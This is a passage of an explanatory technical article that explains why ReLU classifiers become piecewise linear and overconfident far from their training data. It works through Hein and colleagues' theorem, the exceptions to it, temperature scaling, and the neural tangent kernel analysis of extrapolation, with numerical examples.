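# Why ReLU networks extrapolate linearly and become overconfident far from their training data

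## What do confidence and distance from the training data mean for a neural network?

A ReLU network is a neural network whose units pass positive numbers on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero (ReLU is short for "rectified linear unit"). The function it computes is made of linear pieces. Far enough from the training data, its output follows a straight line, whatever the true relationship does there, and a classifier that converts such outputs into probabilities can report near-certainty about inputs unlike any it was trained on. In experiments, however, image classifiers have often become less confident on unfamiliar pictures, with their predictions drifting towards one constant answer. These findings conflict partly because "far" has two meanings in this literature.

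### Networks and logits

A feedforward network passes numbers through a series of layers in one direction. The input x is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a small grey-scale image. Each unit in the first layer multiplies every input number by a weight, adds up the results, adds a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function to the total. The next layer does the same with the outputs of the first. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, write the calculation before activation as Wg + b, where g is the output of the previous layer, W is the table of weights and b is the list of biases. The ReLU activation function, max(0, t), then sets every negative entry to zero. The last layer omits the ReLU, so its outputs can take any value. An older name for this kind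 of network is multilayer perceptron, or MLP. The convolutional layers common in image classifiers are a special case of the same arithmetic.

A toy network with one input and two hidden units illustrates this. The first unit computes max(0, x), the second computes max(0, x − 1), and the output is the first minus twice the second. The output is zero for negative x, rises with slope 1 from x = 0 to x = 1, and falls with slope −1 for all larger x. Even if all the training examples lay between 0 and 2, the network would output exactly −998 at x = 1,000.

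Training sets the weights and biases, usually by gradient descent, which adjusts them in many small steps, each in the direction that reduces a loss. The loss measures how wrong the outputs are on the training examples. For classifiers, the standard loss is the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The loss contains terms only for the training examples, so the output at x = 1,000 is a by-product of the architecture and the path gradient descent took. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) observe in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that although a large network has the capacity to fit almost any function, training by gradient descent constrains what it does outside its data.

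A classifier with K classes has K outputs, one raw score per class. These scores are the logits.

### From logits to confidence

The softmax turns logits into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all of them. Take three classes, cat, dog and horse, with logits 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. Confidence is the largest of these probabilities, here 66.5% for cat. With K classes, it is never below 1/K, its value when all classes are equally likely.

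Confidence depends only on the gaps between logits. Adding 100 to all three logits leaves it unchanged, but doubling them widens the gaps and raises confidence to 86.7%. Tripling them raises it to 95.0%, and multiplying them by ten raises it above 99.99%. The ranking of the animals stays the same. So anything that makes the logits grow in proportion will raise a classifier's confidence, whether or not the picture contains better evidence.

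The toy network becomes a two-class classifier if its output is used as the logit of class A and the logit of class B is fixed at zero. The classes tie at x = 2, and no training example lay beyond that point. The probability of class B is 73% at x = 3 and 99.3% at x = 7, and at x = 1,000 a computer would print it as 100%.

A classifier's confidence should estimate the probability that its prediction is correct. Hein and colleagues point out that softmax is the correct function to pair with the cross-entropy loss for estimating the probability of each class given the input. On familiar inputs, an engineer can check this estimate with labeled test images. If the classifier is well calibrated, it gets about 90% of the images right among those on which it reported about 90% confidence. If it gets only 75% of them right, it is miscalibrated, as neural networks often are even on the task they were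 trained for. The engineer can use the labels to measure the error and rescale the probabilities to fit.

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one unlike those drawn from the training distribution, such as a photograph of a shoe shown to a classifier of handwritten digits. None of the ten possible answers is right, so counting correct answers cannot show what the classifier's confidence should be. In one experiment by Hein and colleagues, a digit classifier had a mean confidence of 99.1% on test digits and 65.4% on pictures of clothing. Confidence was rightly lower on the clothing, but with ten classes it could have fallen as low as 10%. Methods that improve calibration on familiar inputs do not reliably solve this problem. Hein and colleagues cite earlier work on disease detection in which such methods proved unusable for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

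Overconfidence is confidence higher than the evidence warrants. Here it means near-certainty in regions with no training data. Hein and colleagues argue that any classifier should, at a minimum, avoid high-confidence predictions far from its training data. They point out that a car can switch to another sensor when its vision system reports low confidence, and a diagnostic system can refer the case to a doctor, but neither happens if the reported confidence is 99.9%.

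The requirement that a network be uncertain far from its training data assumes that nobody knows whether the learned rule still holds there. Suppose a classifier has learned to separate positive from negative numbers using examples between −5 and 5. Near-certainty that 1,000 is positive would violate the requirement, but it would also be correct. That certainty is justified by outside knowledge that the rule continues unchanged, which the examples do not supply. A designer who has such knowledge may reasonably want the network to extrapolate confidently. In most applications nobody has it, so the requirement is a sensible default.

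### Two meanings of "far"

The support of the training distribution, or training support, is the set of inputs that the process behind the training data can produce. The training set is a finite sample of these inputs. Xu and colleagues define extrapolation as prediction on a domain larger than the training support, and they measure extrapolation error as the average loss on inputs outside it. Nobody can specify the support for photographs, so experimenters use inputs they are sure lie outside it, such as random noise or a dataset of different objects.

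An input can lie inside the convex hull of a training set, which contains every weighted average of the set's members, without resembling any of them. For example, the pixel-by-pixel average of a 3 and a 7 lies inside the hull of a set of digit images but is a smudge. A common convention nevertheless counts a prediction inside the hull as interpolation and one outside as extrapolation. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, found that hull membership does not seem to be the relevant criterion and that measures of closeness to the training set track a network's accuracy better.

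"Far" can mean large in norm. The norm of an input is its length as a vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A ray starts at a point, usually the origin, and continues forever in one direction. A ray from the origin consists of the inputs tv, where v is a fixed direction and t grows from zero without limit. If the training data are bounded, the inputs along every such ray eventually get farther and farther from all of the data.

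"Far" can also mean unlike the training data while still a valid input. An image file stores each pixel in a fixed range, which researchers usually rescale to run from 0 to 1. A digit image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 entries, so its norm cannot exceed 28. The origin is the all-black image, and moving outward along a ray brightens the image. If the brightest pixel starts at 0.5, one doubling brings it to the maximum of 1. The clothing pictures above stayed within the permitted range, but a digit classifier still should not be confident about them.

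If the training data is bounded, an input with a large enough norm is always unlike it, but an input can be unlike the training data without having a large norm. The theorems concern inputs with large norms. Hein and colleagues proved that, under a mild condition, the confidence of a ReLU classifier approaches 100% along almost every ray from the origin. They state that this result does not directly apply to images, whose pixel values are bounded. Xu and colleagues also study behavior along directions from the origin. Most tests instead use inputs that are unlike the training data but not necessarily larger, by training on one set of pictures and recording the confidence on another. Modest confidence on strange but valid pictures therefore does not contradict the theorem, and the theorem alone is not enough to predict the confidence on such pictures. It applies more directly to data with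 no fixed upper limit, such as sensor readings, where a fault or a wrong unit can produce a value a thousand times too large.

### Evidence before 2018

*Extrapolation and Spectral Bias of Neural Nets with Hadamard Product* (2022) traces the study of extrapolation in neural networks back to at least 1990. Some of the earliest problems appeared in fault diagnosis, where a network uses sensor readings from an industrial process to identify what has gone wrong. Mark Kramer and J. A. Leonard reported anomalous behaviour of multilayer perceptrons in such an application in 1990 and 1991.

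Kramer's (1992) lecture slides, *Fault Detection & Diagnosis Using Neural Network Approaches*, illustrate the problem with three classes, two sensors and thirty training examples per class. His networks used the sigmoid, an S-shaped activation that levels off at both ends, and had no softmax. Each output separately estimated the probability of one class. Outputs that did not add up to one were a sign of too little training data in the region, though a sum of one did not prove that there was enough. A softmax removes this warning because its outputs add up to one for every input.

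Kramer preferred radial basis function networks for diagnosis. Each hidden unit has a stored centre, and its response follows a Gaussian curve that fades to zero as the input moves away from that centre. An operator can flag an input as novel when even the most active unit's response falls below a cutoff, such as 0.5. These networks could therefore meet the minimal requirement a quarter of a century before anyone proved that ReLU classifiers violate it.

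In *Extrapolation and interpolation in neural network classifiers*, Barnard and Wessels (1992) defended the perceptron, attributing the anomalies to a mismatch between application and technique. They noted that some tasks need only interpolation while others also need extrapolation, and the perceptron did well in their simulations of suitable tasks. Xu and colleagues cite this paper and one that Haley and Soloway published the same year for the finding that MLPs fail to extrapolate simple polynomials. Barnard and Wessels's abstract is about classifiers and does not mention polynomials, so the citation may fit Haley and Soloway better.

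Later work tested an even simpler target, the identity function, where the network only has to return its input. *Representation and Extrapolation in Multilayer Perceptrons* (Browne, 2002) found that the input encoding markedly affects whether a network extrapolates this function. *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units* (2018) trained networks with various activation functions on numbers between −5 and 5 and tested them between −20 and 20, averaging over 100 models for each plotted point. Many of the networks could in principle have represented the identity function exactly, but error rose steeply on both sides of the training range for every nonlinear activation. Sigmoid and tanh networks failed consistently. Networks with PReLU, a ReLU variant with an adjustable slope for negative inputs, did somewhat better because they had learned to be almost linear.

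*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) is the best-known early demonstration that involved confidence, unlike these regression experiments. It tested two trained image classifiers, a small ReLU network for MNIST digits and the larger AlexNet, which sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. For each classifier, an evolutionary algorithm repeatedly mutated images at random and kept a new image if it received higher confidence for some class than any earlier image had. One version mutated pixels independently and produced images resembling television static. The other built images from smooth mathematical patterns and produced regular textures.

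Both versions fooled the digit classifier within 200 generations, reaching a median confidence of 99.99% on images that no person would read as digits. The static was much less effective against AlexNet. After 20,000 generations its median confidence was only 21.59%, although 45 of the 1,000 classes had an image at 99% or more. The patterned images reached a median of 88.11% in 5,000 generations, about the same as for natural photographs. Adding the fooling images to the training set as a separate class did not fix the digit classifier, because the algorithm could evolve new ones for each retrained network.

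Every one of these images had legal pixel values, so they are far from the data in the second sense only, and arguably not very far. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that many contained fragments of the class in question: the "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. The images were also selected by a long search for high confidence, so they are poor evidence about the confidence a typical strange input receives. For example, the digit classifier of Hein and colleagues had a mean confidence of 46.3% on blurred noise images. After an optimiser had altered the same kind of noise to raise confidence, changing no pixel by more than 0.3, the mean was 100%.

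## Why does a ReLU classifier become certain far from its data?

Hein and colleagues prove their theorem about rays from the origin in two steps. They first show that, far enough along any ray, each logit changes linearly with distance. They then show that when the logits grow apart in this way, the softmax probability of the largest one approaches 1.

### One affine map for each activation pattern

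For a given input, a hidden unit is active if its total is positive and inactive if it outputs zero. The list of active and inactive units is the activation pattern. As long as the pattern stays the same, each ReLU merely multiplies its total by 1 or by 0. In a network with two hidden layers, the logits are then

f(x) = W₃D₂(W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

where D₁ and D₂ are diagonal matrices with a 1 for every active unit and a 0 for every inactive one. Multiplying out the brackets gives f(x) = Vx + a, with

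V = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁ and a = W₃D₂W₂D₁b₁ + W₃D₂b₂ + b₃.

More layers only make the products longer. V has one row per class and one column per input number. Ulmer and Cinà (2020) point out in *Know Your Limits* that V is also the network's Jacobian, meaning that each entry is the rate at which one logit changes with one input number.

Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, work through a small network with two inputs, x and y, two hidden layers of three units each, and no biases. At the input (1, 2), the totals in the first layer are 1, 2 and −2, so the layer passes on 1, 2 and 0. The totals in the second layer are 1, 2 and 0, and the output is 1 − 2 + 0 = −1. The first two units of each layer are active and the third is inactive. Every input with x > 0 and y > x produces this same pattern and has the output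 −x.

The inputs that share a pattern form a convex set. A first-layer total is an affine function of the input, so the inputs for which it is positive form a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. Among inputs that share a first-layer pattern, the second-layer totals are also affine, so each adds another half-space. Continuing through the network gives one half-space per hidden unit, and the inputs with the full pattern are those that lie in all of them. The set is convex because the straight line between any two of its points stays inside every half-space, and therefore inside the set.

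The number of activation patterns is also finite, at most 2ᴺ for a network with N hidden units. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) gives the same bound for convolutional networks. Real networks seem to have far fewer patterns. In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) trained fully connected networks on MNIST digits and counted the regions on planes through the origin and two training images. The count started near N²/2 and changed little during training. For 60 hidden units, N²/2 is 1,800, while 2⁶⁰ is more than a billion billion.

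Stargalla and colleagues found six non-equivalent definitions of "linear region" in the literature. Some authors group inputs by activation pattern and others by the affine function the network computes. The second grouping can produce non-convex sets. For example, the small network above has seven activation patterns but only three affine functions: 0, −x and −y. It outputs −y at (−5, −0.1) and (1, 0.9), but 0 at their midpoint, (−2, 0.4). The proof depends on convexity, so its regions must be defined by activation pattern. Hanin and Rolnick show that these regions are convex for every piecewise linear activation. Most authors call the regions polytopes, although strictly a polytope is bounded, and the regions that matter far from the data extend to infinity.

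### Every ray ends in one region

Hein and colleagues show in Lemma 3.1 that every ray from the origin eventually stays in one linear region. For any input x, there are a number α > 0 and a linear region Q such that tx lies in Q for every t ≥ α.

To prove this, we use the fact that each region is convex, so the values of t for which tx lies inside it, if there are any, form a single interval. For example, if a region contains the points at t = 3 and t = 8, it contains every point between them. Together the intervals cover every t ≥ 0, since every input belongs to some region. A finite number of intervals of finite length cannot cover an infinite half-line, so one of them has no upper end. Once the ray enters that region, it stays there. Hein and colleagues instead argue by contradiction. A ray that kept changing regions would have to return to one it had left, and convexity rules that out.

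The argument depends on the number of linear pieces being finite. An activation shaped like an endless triangle wave is also made of straight pieces, but a network built from it could keep changing slope forever. The argument applies to a half-line in any direction from any starting point, such as a training example, not only from the origin.

The lemma holds for every setting of the weights, trained or random. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) distinguish such results about what an architecture can represent from Xu and colleagues' analysis of what gradient descent converges to. Training determines which affine map a ReLU network follows far out along a ray, but the network always becomes affine eventually, however it is trained. Rocha and colleagues also warn that the result does not carry over automatically to smooth activations such as GELU. The lemma gives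 no value for α, so the last bend could come just outside the data or a million times farther out.

### Which layers the proof covers

The proof needs a network that is affine on each of finitely many convex regions. Hein and colleagues list the common layers that preserve this property:

- Fully connected and convolutional layers are affine before the activation.
- Residual layers and other skip connections add an earlier layer's output to a later one, and the sum of two affine functions is affine.
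- Average pooling replaces a small group of values with their mean, which is a linear operation.
- Max pooling keeps the largest value of a group. Finding the largest means comparing affine functions, and each comparison adds one more half-space.
- Leaky ReLU multiplies negative totals by a small constant instead of zero, so the matrices D₁ and D₂ contain that constant where they would otherwise contain 0.

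*Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) adds dense networks, in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers. A network with batch normalisation is also piecewise linear after training, because the normalisation then shifts and rescales activations by stored constants. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues note in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2024) that batch normalisation keeps the logits bounded on the training set but not on arbitrarily distant test inputs.

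The proof does not cover layer normalisation, because it computes its shift and scale from each input. It turns the activations (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30) into the same output, so the network is no longer affine along the ray. Rashid and colleagues conclude that the logits after such a layer stay bounded.

Softmax attention, the central operation of transformers, replaces each vector in a sequence with a weighted average of vectors computed from the whole sequence. The weights come from a softmax over products of such vectors, so they vary smoothly with the input, and they multiply vectors that also vary with it. The result is not piecewise affine, so the proof does not apply. Attention without normalisation may well still behave similarly far from the data, because as the input grows, the weights usually concentrate on a single position and the output again grows in proportion to the input.

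### The steepest logit wins

In the last region, the logit of class k at the point tx is

f_k(tx) = s_k t + a_k

where s_k is the product of the k-th row of V with x. This is the final slope of class k along the ray. Theorem 3.1 of Hein and colleagues follows by putting these straight lines into the softmax. Suppose that class A has a larger final slope than every other class. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by the exponential of A's logit gives

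P(A) = 1 / (1 + S)

where S is the sum, over all other classes k, of exp(−(s_A − s_k)t + a_k − a_A). Every slope difference s_A − s_k is positive, so each term shrinks to zero as t grows, and P(A) approaches 1.

The same formula gives the speed. One minus the confidence equals S/(1 + S), which is smaller than S. Write g for the difference between the largest and second-largest slopes and c for the largest of the differences a_k − a_A. With K classes, the distance from certainty is then at most

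(K − 1) eᶜ e⁻ᵍᵗ.

It falls exponentially, shrinking by at least a factor of ten each time t increases by 2.3/g. The intercepts affect only the starting level.

Only the differences between slopes matter. The logits of three classes with final slopes of −1, −2 and −5 all fall towards minus infinity, but if the intercepts are equal, the first class already has a probability of 99.995% at t = 10. The calculation doesn't use the number of training examples in that direction or their classes.

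Rashid and colleagues prove a converse for any softmax classifier. If confidence tends to 100% along a ray, the gap between the largest logit and each of the others must grow without limit. Radial basis function networks avoid certainty far from the data because their logits approach zero there, and so do the gaps between them.

A network with one input and three hidden units makes the theorem concrete. Let z be the logit of class A minus the logit of class B, with

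z(x) = 2ReLU(x) − 1.5ReLU(x − 2) − ReLU(−x − 1).

The probability of class A is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Of the eight conceivable activation patterns, four occur:

- Below x = −1 only the third unit is active, and z = x + 1.
- From −1 to 0 no unit is active, z = 0 and the classes tie.
- From 0 to 2 only the first unit is active, and z = 2x.
- Above x = 2 the first two units are active, and z = 0.5x + 3.

Suppose all the training inputs lie between −3 and 3. At x = 2, z is 4 and the confidence in class A is 0.982. Beyond that point, the second unit cuts the slope from 2 to 0.5, which slows the approach to certainty but doesn't stop it. The slope gap g is now 0.5, so the probability of class B shrinks tenfold with every 4.6 units of distance. At x = 10, z is 8 and the confidence in class A is 0.9997. At x = 100, z is 53 and the probability of class B is about 10⁻²³. In the other direction, z(−10) = −9,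 which gives class B a probability of 0.9999.

### Where the theorem fails

Hein and colleagues state the theorem under the condition that V has no two identical rows in any region, but the proof only requires that a single class have the largest slope along the ray in the region where the ray eventually stays. The result therefore still holds if the identical rows occur in a bounded region or belong to two classes that both have smaller slopes.

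Two classes can tie for the largest slope even though their rows differ. The inputs x for which two different rows give the same slope form a flat boundary through the origin, which has zero volume. There are finitely many regions and pairs of classes, so all these boundaries together have zero volume, which is why the theorem holds for "almost any" input. Along a tied ray, the gap between the two largest logits stays constant, so confidence levels off. If that gap is 1 and all other logits drop further and further below these two, confidence approaches 73%.

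Such rays run parallel to a decision boundary, the line on which two classes are equally likely. Ulmer and Cinà saw this effect when they trained a classifier on two interlocking crescents of points. The classifier's uncertainty barely changed with the input over large open areas, but it stayed sensitive to the input in strips along the decision boundaries, even far from the data.

At any finite distance, these strips cover some of the directions. If there are two inputs and z equals the first, confidence is below 99.9% wherever that input is between −6.9 and 6.9. This strip covers 49% of a circle of radius 10 around the origin, 4.4% at radius 100 and 0.44% at radius 1,000. The result for "almost every direction" applies in the limit, and a classifier can still be unsure in many directions at moderate distances.

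A more serious exception occurs when every unit in a hidden layer is inactive. Without skip connections, the output then does not depend on the input. V is zero, so its rows are identical and the logits are constant. In the worked example, this happens only between −1 and 0. Without the third hidden unit, it would happen for every negative x, and the classifier's confidence would stay at 50% however far x was from zero. Unlike a tie, this exception can fill a solid cone of directions, and small changes to the weights do not remove it. The constant prediction can also have high confidence. For example, two final logits fixed at 3 and 0 give 95% confidence everywhere in the cone.

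Hein and colleagues call it "hardly imaginable" that a normally trained network ever has identical rows unless its output is constant anyway. That exception is the most likely case, since a network can be constant in one unbounded region and vary everywhere else. They note that a violation would invalidate the theorem only for points in the affected region. It also seems impossible to them that all the unbounded regions would violate the condition unless someone enforced this, and they say that how to do so during training is a completely open question.

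A rough calculation suggests that a wide layer is unlikely to become entirely inactive far from the data. Far along a ray, the biases hardly matter. If the weights are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, as they usually are before training, each first-layer unit is then inactive with probability one half. The chance that all n units in the layer are inactive is 2⁻ⁿ, which is about one in a thousand for ten units and less than one in 10³⁰ for a hundred. The same chance applies to each later layer as long as the layer before it has at least one active unit. Training can make units resemble one another, so these figures are only a guide, and the theorem could plausibly fail at a narrow layer. Leaky ReLU units never switch off completely, so networks that use them avoid this failure.

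A little direct evidence comes from the crescents experiment, where Ulmer and Cinà checked how often V contained a zero, which would violate a condition of their theorems. About 6.3% of the plotted points did, all in a single unbounded region. They take this as a sign that their condition holds reasonably often, and they expect violations to be rare because gradients seldom vanish in ReLU networks. A single zero means that one logit does not depend on one input, which is not enough to produce a tie. Still, trained weights rarely cancel exactly, so the zeros throughout this unbounded region probably come from inactive units. Hein and colleagues provide stronger support for image classifiers, where they could always reach an overconfident prediction by scaling up random noise.

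### Scaling only some of the inputs

In practice, one measurement often leaves its usual range while the others stay within theirs. Hoffmann and Klein (2026) study such a case in *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression*. Their networks predict a patient's disease stage from a brain scan and the date. The training data run from 2005 to 2008, and the later test data from 2016 to 2025. The scans remain ordinary brain scans, but the date moves steadily away from the training dates.

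They extend the theorem to this situation by absorbing the constant inputs into the first layer's biases, since those inputs add a fixed amount to each unit's total. This leaves a smaller ReLU network whose only inputs are the growing ones, and the original theorem applies to it. Hoffmann and Klein report that predictions already reach their limiting form at practical horizons, such as a few years beyond the dates in a patient's record.

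However, their corollary keeps the original condition that no two rows of V are identical, which is not quite enough. For example, the logits x₁ and x₁ + 5x₂ have different rows, (1, 0) and (1, 5), but if only x₁ grows, the gap between them stays at 5x₂ and confidence never changes. In the disease model, this would happen if increasing the date raised the logits of all the stages equally. The rows must differ in the entries for the growing inputs. Ulmer and Cinà's version, for a single growing input, correctly requires the entries in that input's column of V to be distinct. With this correction the result holds, and an exact tie between these entries is as unlikely in a trained network as identical rows are in the original theorem.

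### Temperature and rejection thresholds

Temperature scaling, a common way to recalibrate a classifier on familiar inputs, divides every logit by a constant T before the softmax. This is equivalent to dividing the last layer's weights and biases by T, so the result is another ReLU network with the same regions and the same winning class along every ray. Its slopes are smaller by a factor of T, so the classifier still becomes certain, but farther from the data.

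The worked example gives these values for the confidence in class A:

| x | z(x) | T = 1 | T = 10 | T = 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.982 | 0.599 | 0.542 |
| 10 | 8 | 0.9997 | 0.690 | 0.583 |
| 100 | 53 | above 0.9999 | 0.995 | 0.901 |
| 1,000 | 503 | above 0.9999 | above 0.9999 | above 0.9999 |

With a temperature of T = 10, confidence passes 99.9% at about x = 132 instead of x = 7.8. Keeping it near 90% at x = 100 requires a temperature of 24, which lowers confidence to only 54% at x = 2, among the training data. Even then, confidence is still almost 100% at x = 1,000. A temperature that increased with distance from the data could work, but the engineer would need a separate way to measure that distance.

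Hein and colleagues make the same objection to a detection method by Liang, Li and Srikant, which combines temperature scaling with a small change to the input. That change moves the input toward higher confidence, so it cannot help detect an input on which the classifier is already overconfident.

A reject option lets a classifier decline to answer when its confidence is below some threshold. On almost every ray, confidence eventually exceeds any threshold short of 100%, so the classifier accepts everything beyond some distance. Raising the threshold makes the classifier reject more of the familiar inputs. In the example, confidence never exceeds 98.9% between x = −3 and x = 3, so a threshold of 99% would reject every training input while accepting everything above x = 3.2 or below x = −5.6.

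Other measures of uncertainty have the same problem if they depend only on the class probabilities. Entropy, which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally likely, falls toward zero along the same rays. Ulmer and Cinà prove that several such measures, including some that compare the predictions of several networks, converge to fixed values as one input feature grows.

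If the classifier's output includes the logits, it can help identify these inputs, so Hein and colleagues' conclusion that no technique operating on the output can do so is too strong. In the example, the size of z never exceeds 4.5 on the training range but reaches 53 at x = 100. A rule that flagged any gap larger than those seen in training would eventually flag inputs on every ray where the classifier becomes certain, because the gap must grow without limit. The softmax hides this growth because it turns both 53 and 503 into a probability of practically 1. However, the rule would react late on rays where the gap grows slowly, and it would miss strange inputs whose logits are of ordinary size.

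## How soon does a trained network become linear outside its data?

Suppose we add one hidden unit that contributes 5·ReLU(x − 1,000) to the output of a ReLU network that fits data between −3 and 3. The new unit outputs zero on every training example, so the training loss doesn't change. But the network now bends at x = 1,000, and its final slope to the right is larger by 5. The location of the last bend and the slope after it therefore depend on which network gradient descent finds among the many that fit the data, because a finite number of regions and a perfect fit don't determine them.

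Xu and colleagues answered this question for very wide networks using the neural tangent kernel (NTK), a similarity function between inputs that Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in 2018.

### From gradient descent to kernel regression

The gradient ∇f(x) lists how fast the network's output at x changes with each weight and bias. For two inputs x and x′, the kernel multiplies the matching entries of the two gradients and adds them up:

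K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

If K(x, x′) is large, a training step that corrects an error at x′ also moves the output at x a long way. Take the squared loss, ½Σ(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)², and let the steps of gradient descent become infinitesimally small. The output at any input x then changes with training time s at the rate

df(x)/ds = −Σ K(x, xᵢ)(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ).

The output at a distant x moves only because the kernel links x to the training examples.

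In an ordinary network K changes during training, because the gradients depend on the weights. In a wider network each weight has to move less to fit the data. With suitably scaled random starting weights, K approaches a fixed function as the width goes to infinity, and this limit is the NTK. Xu and colleagues say that a network is in the "NTK regime" if it is infinitely wide, starts from such weights and trains in infinitesimal steps. The equation above is then linear, and training ends at

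f(x) = Σ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ),

where the numbers αᵢ solve the n equations f(xᵢ) = yᵢ. This is kernel regression. The formula assumes that the network's output is zero before training. Otherwise the random initial function adds a slope of its own, which the data only partly correct.

We can also write the same function as f(x) = φ(x) · β, where φ(x) is the infinite list of gradient entries and β is a list of coefficients. Many β fit the data, and gradient descent ends at the one with the smallest norm. To prove this, Xu and colleagues split β into a part built from the lists φ(xᵢ) for the training inputs xᵢ and a part at right angles to all of them. The second part adds to the norm without changing the training predictions, so the minimum-norm fit has none of it. The kernel regression solution has none either, because it is a sum of multiples of the φ(xᵢ).

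For a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, the kernel has a closed form. Write x̂ = (x, 1) for the input with a 1 appended, so that the bias becomes one more weight. A hidden unit with weights w supplies two kinds of feature. The derivative with respect to its outgoing weight is ReLU(w · x̂). The derivative with respect to its incoming weights is a multiple of x̂ if the unit is active and zero otherwise. Averaging the products of these features over Gaussian weights gives, up to a constant that cancels in the regression,

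K(x, x′) = ‖x̂‖ ‖x̂′‖ κ(cos θ), with κ(u) = [2u(π − arccos u) + √(1 − u²)]/π,

where θ is the angle between x̂ and x̂′.

### The slope settles as the units stop switching

Theorem 1 of Xu and colleagues concerns such a network in the NTK regime with squared loss. Let v be a direction of length 1. For every step h > 0, the average slope between tv and (t + h)v,

[f((t + h)v) − f(tv)]/h,

approaches a constant β_v as t grows. The error is O(1/t), meaning at most some constant divided by t. Both the constant and the final slope β_v depend on the direction and the training data.

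The proof works by tracking which units have yet to switch on or off. At distance t the extended input is (tv, 1), which points in the same direction as (v, 1/t). As t grows, this direction turns towards (v, 0), and the angle left to turn is arctan(1/t), or roughly 1/t. A unit will switch only if the plane where its total is zero lies within that angle. Gaussian weights are equally likely to point in any direction, so the share of units yet to switch is arctan(1/t)/π. This share is 6.3% at t = 5, 3.2% at t = 10 and 0.3% at t = 100.

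The average slope then has two parts:

- Units in the same state at both points have features that change in proportion to h. Their total contribution differs from its limit only because of the units that have yet to switch, which leaves an error of order 1/t.
- Units that switch between the two points make up a share of order h/(t(t + h)). Each adds or removes a feature of size about t + h, and the average slope divides this by h, so their contribution is also of order 1/t.

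Both errors vanish as t grows, which leaves β_v.

The closed form of the kernel gives the result more quickly. Along the ray, the length of (tv, 1) grows like t, while its angle to each extended training input x̂ᵢ settles at a limit θᵢ, the angle between (v, 0) and x̂ᵢ. The final slope is therefore

β_v = Σ αᵢ ‖x̂ᵢ‖ κ(cos θᵢ).

Every training example can contribute, including those on the far side of the origin. This route also shows that the O(1/t) bound is loose. Because of the kernel's form, f(tv) equals t·G(1/t) for some function G. This function is smooth near zero, since (v, 0) is never parallel to an extended training input, whose last entry is 1. Expanding G gives

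f(tv) = G(0)t + G′(0) + G″(0)/(2t) + …

The first term is t times the slope of the final straight line, and the second is that line's intercept. The slope of the remainder shrinks like 1/t², so for a fixed training set the two errors of order 1/t in the proof must cancel.

Xu and colleagues state the theorem for one hidden layer and say that their technique may extend to deeper networks. The kernel argument does extend if the biases enter only at the first layer, because the deeper kernel has the same form with a different κ. If the final slope is nonzero, the output grows without limit. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) likewise finds that standard networks "explode" outside the training domain unless they contain layer normalisation.

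Neither Theorem 1 nor the result of Hein and colleagues implies the other, although Rocha and colleagues call Theorem 1 a sharper statement. An infinitely wide network can have infinitely many bends, so the lemma of Hein and colleagues does not apply to it, and its output may approach a straight line without ever becoming one.

### An example with two training points

Take one input and two training examples, f(−1) = −1 and f(1) = 1. The extended inputs are (−1, 1) and (1, 1). Both have length √2 and they are perpendicular. Since κ(1) = 2 and κ(0) = 1/π, the kernel is 4 between each point and itself and 2/π between the two points. By symmetry the coefficients are −a and a, with a = 1/(4 − 2/π) = 0.297. For t ≥ 1, the formula works out to

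f(t) = a[2t + 1 + (4t·arctan(1/t) − 2)/π].

As t grows, 4t·arctan(1/t) approaches 4, so f(t) ≈ 0.595t + 0.487.

| t | f(t) | Slope at t | Line through the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.703 (just outside) | 1 |
| 2 | 1.65 | 0.619 | 2 |
| 5 | 3.45 | 0.597 | 5 |
| 10 | 6.43 | 0.595 | 10 |

The output is nearly straight from t = 5 onward, where its slope is within half a percent of its final value. But that final slope is 0.595, while the line through the two examples has slope 1. The biases cause the difference here, since the kernel of a network without them would give exactly f(t) = t.

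The speed depends on the units of measurement. Move the two training inputs to −r and r, with labels of equal size and opposite sign. The slope at t > r then exceeds the final slope by the fraction

(2/π)(arctan(1/t) − t/(t² + 1)),

whatever r is. If r = 100, the function is straight from the last data point onwards to within one part in a million. If r = 0.01, the slope just outside the data is almost twice its final value, and it is still 18% too high at t = 1, a hundred times beyond the data. The starting biases have a typical size of 1, so half of all the units switch within a distance of 1 from the origin along any line through it. A network trained on inputs much smaller than that keeps bending long after it has left the data.

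### The check on finite networks

Xu and colleagues also tested networks of ordinary size, with two or four layers of 64 to 512 units. The networks learned quadratic functions, sums of cosines, sums of square roots and the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute values of the inputs). The inputs had one, two or eight dimensions and came from a cube or sphere that extended 0.5 or 1 from the origin. Each training set had 20,000 examples. They varied the learning rate, batch size and initialisation, which gave more than 2,000 combinations of data and settings.

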